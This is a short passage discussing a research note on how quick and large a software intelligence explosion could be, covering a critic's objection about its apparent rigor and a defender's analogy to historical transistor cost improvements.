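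Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note. A longer treatment, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes a simulation and several economic models. One critic objected that it looked more rigorous than the evidence justified, since the estimate of how far machines could surpass human learning came from a short list of possible advantages. In a related discussion, a defender noted that the cost of transistors improved by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so gains of this size have happened. But early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, so they had more room to improve than a learner that already matches the brain may have.
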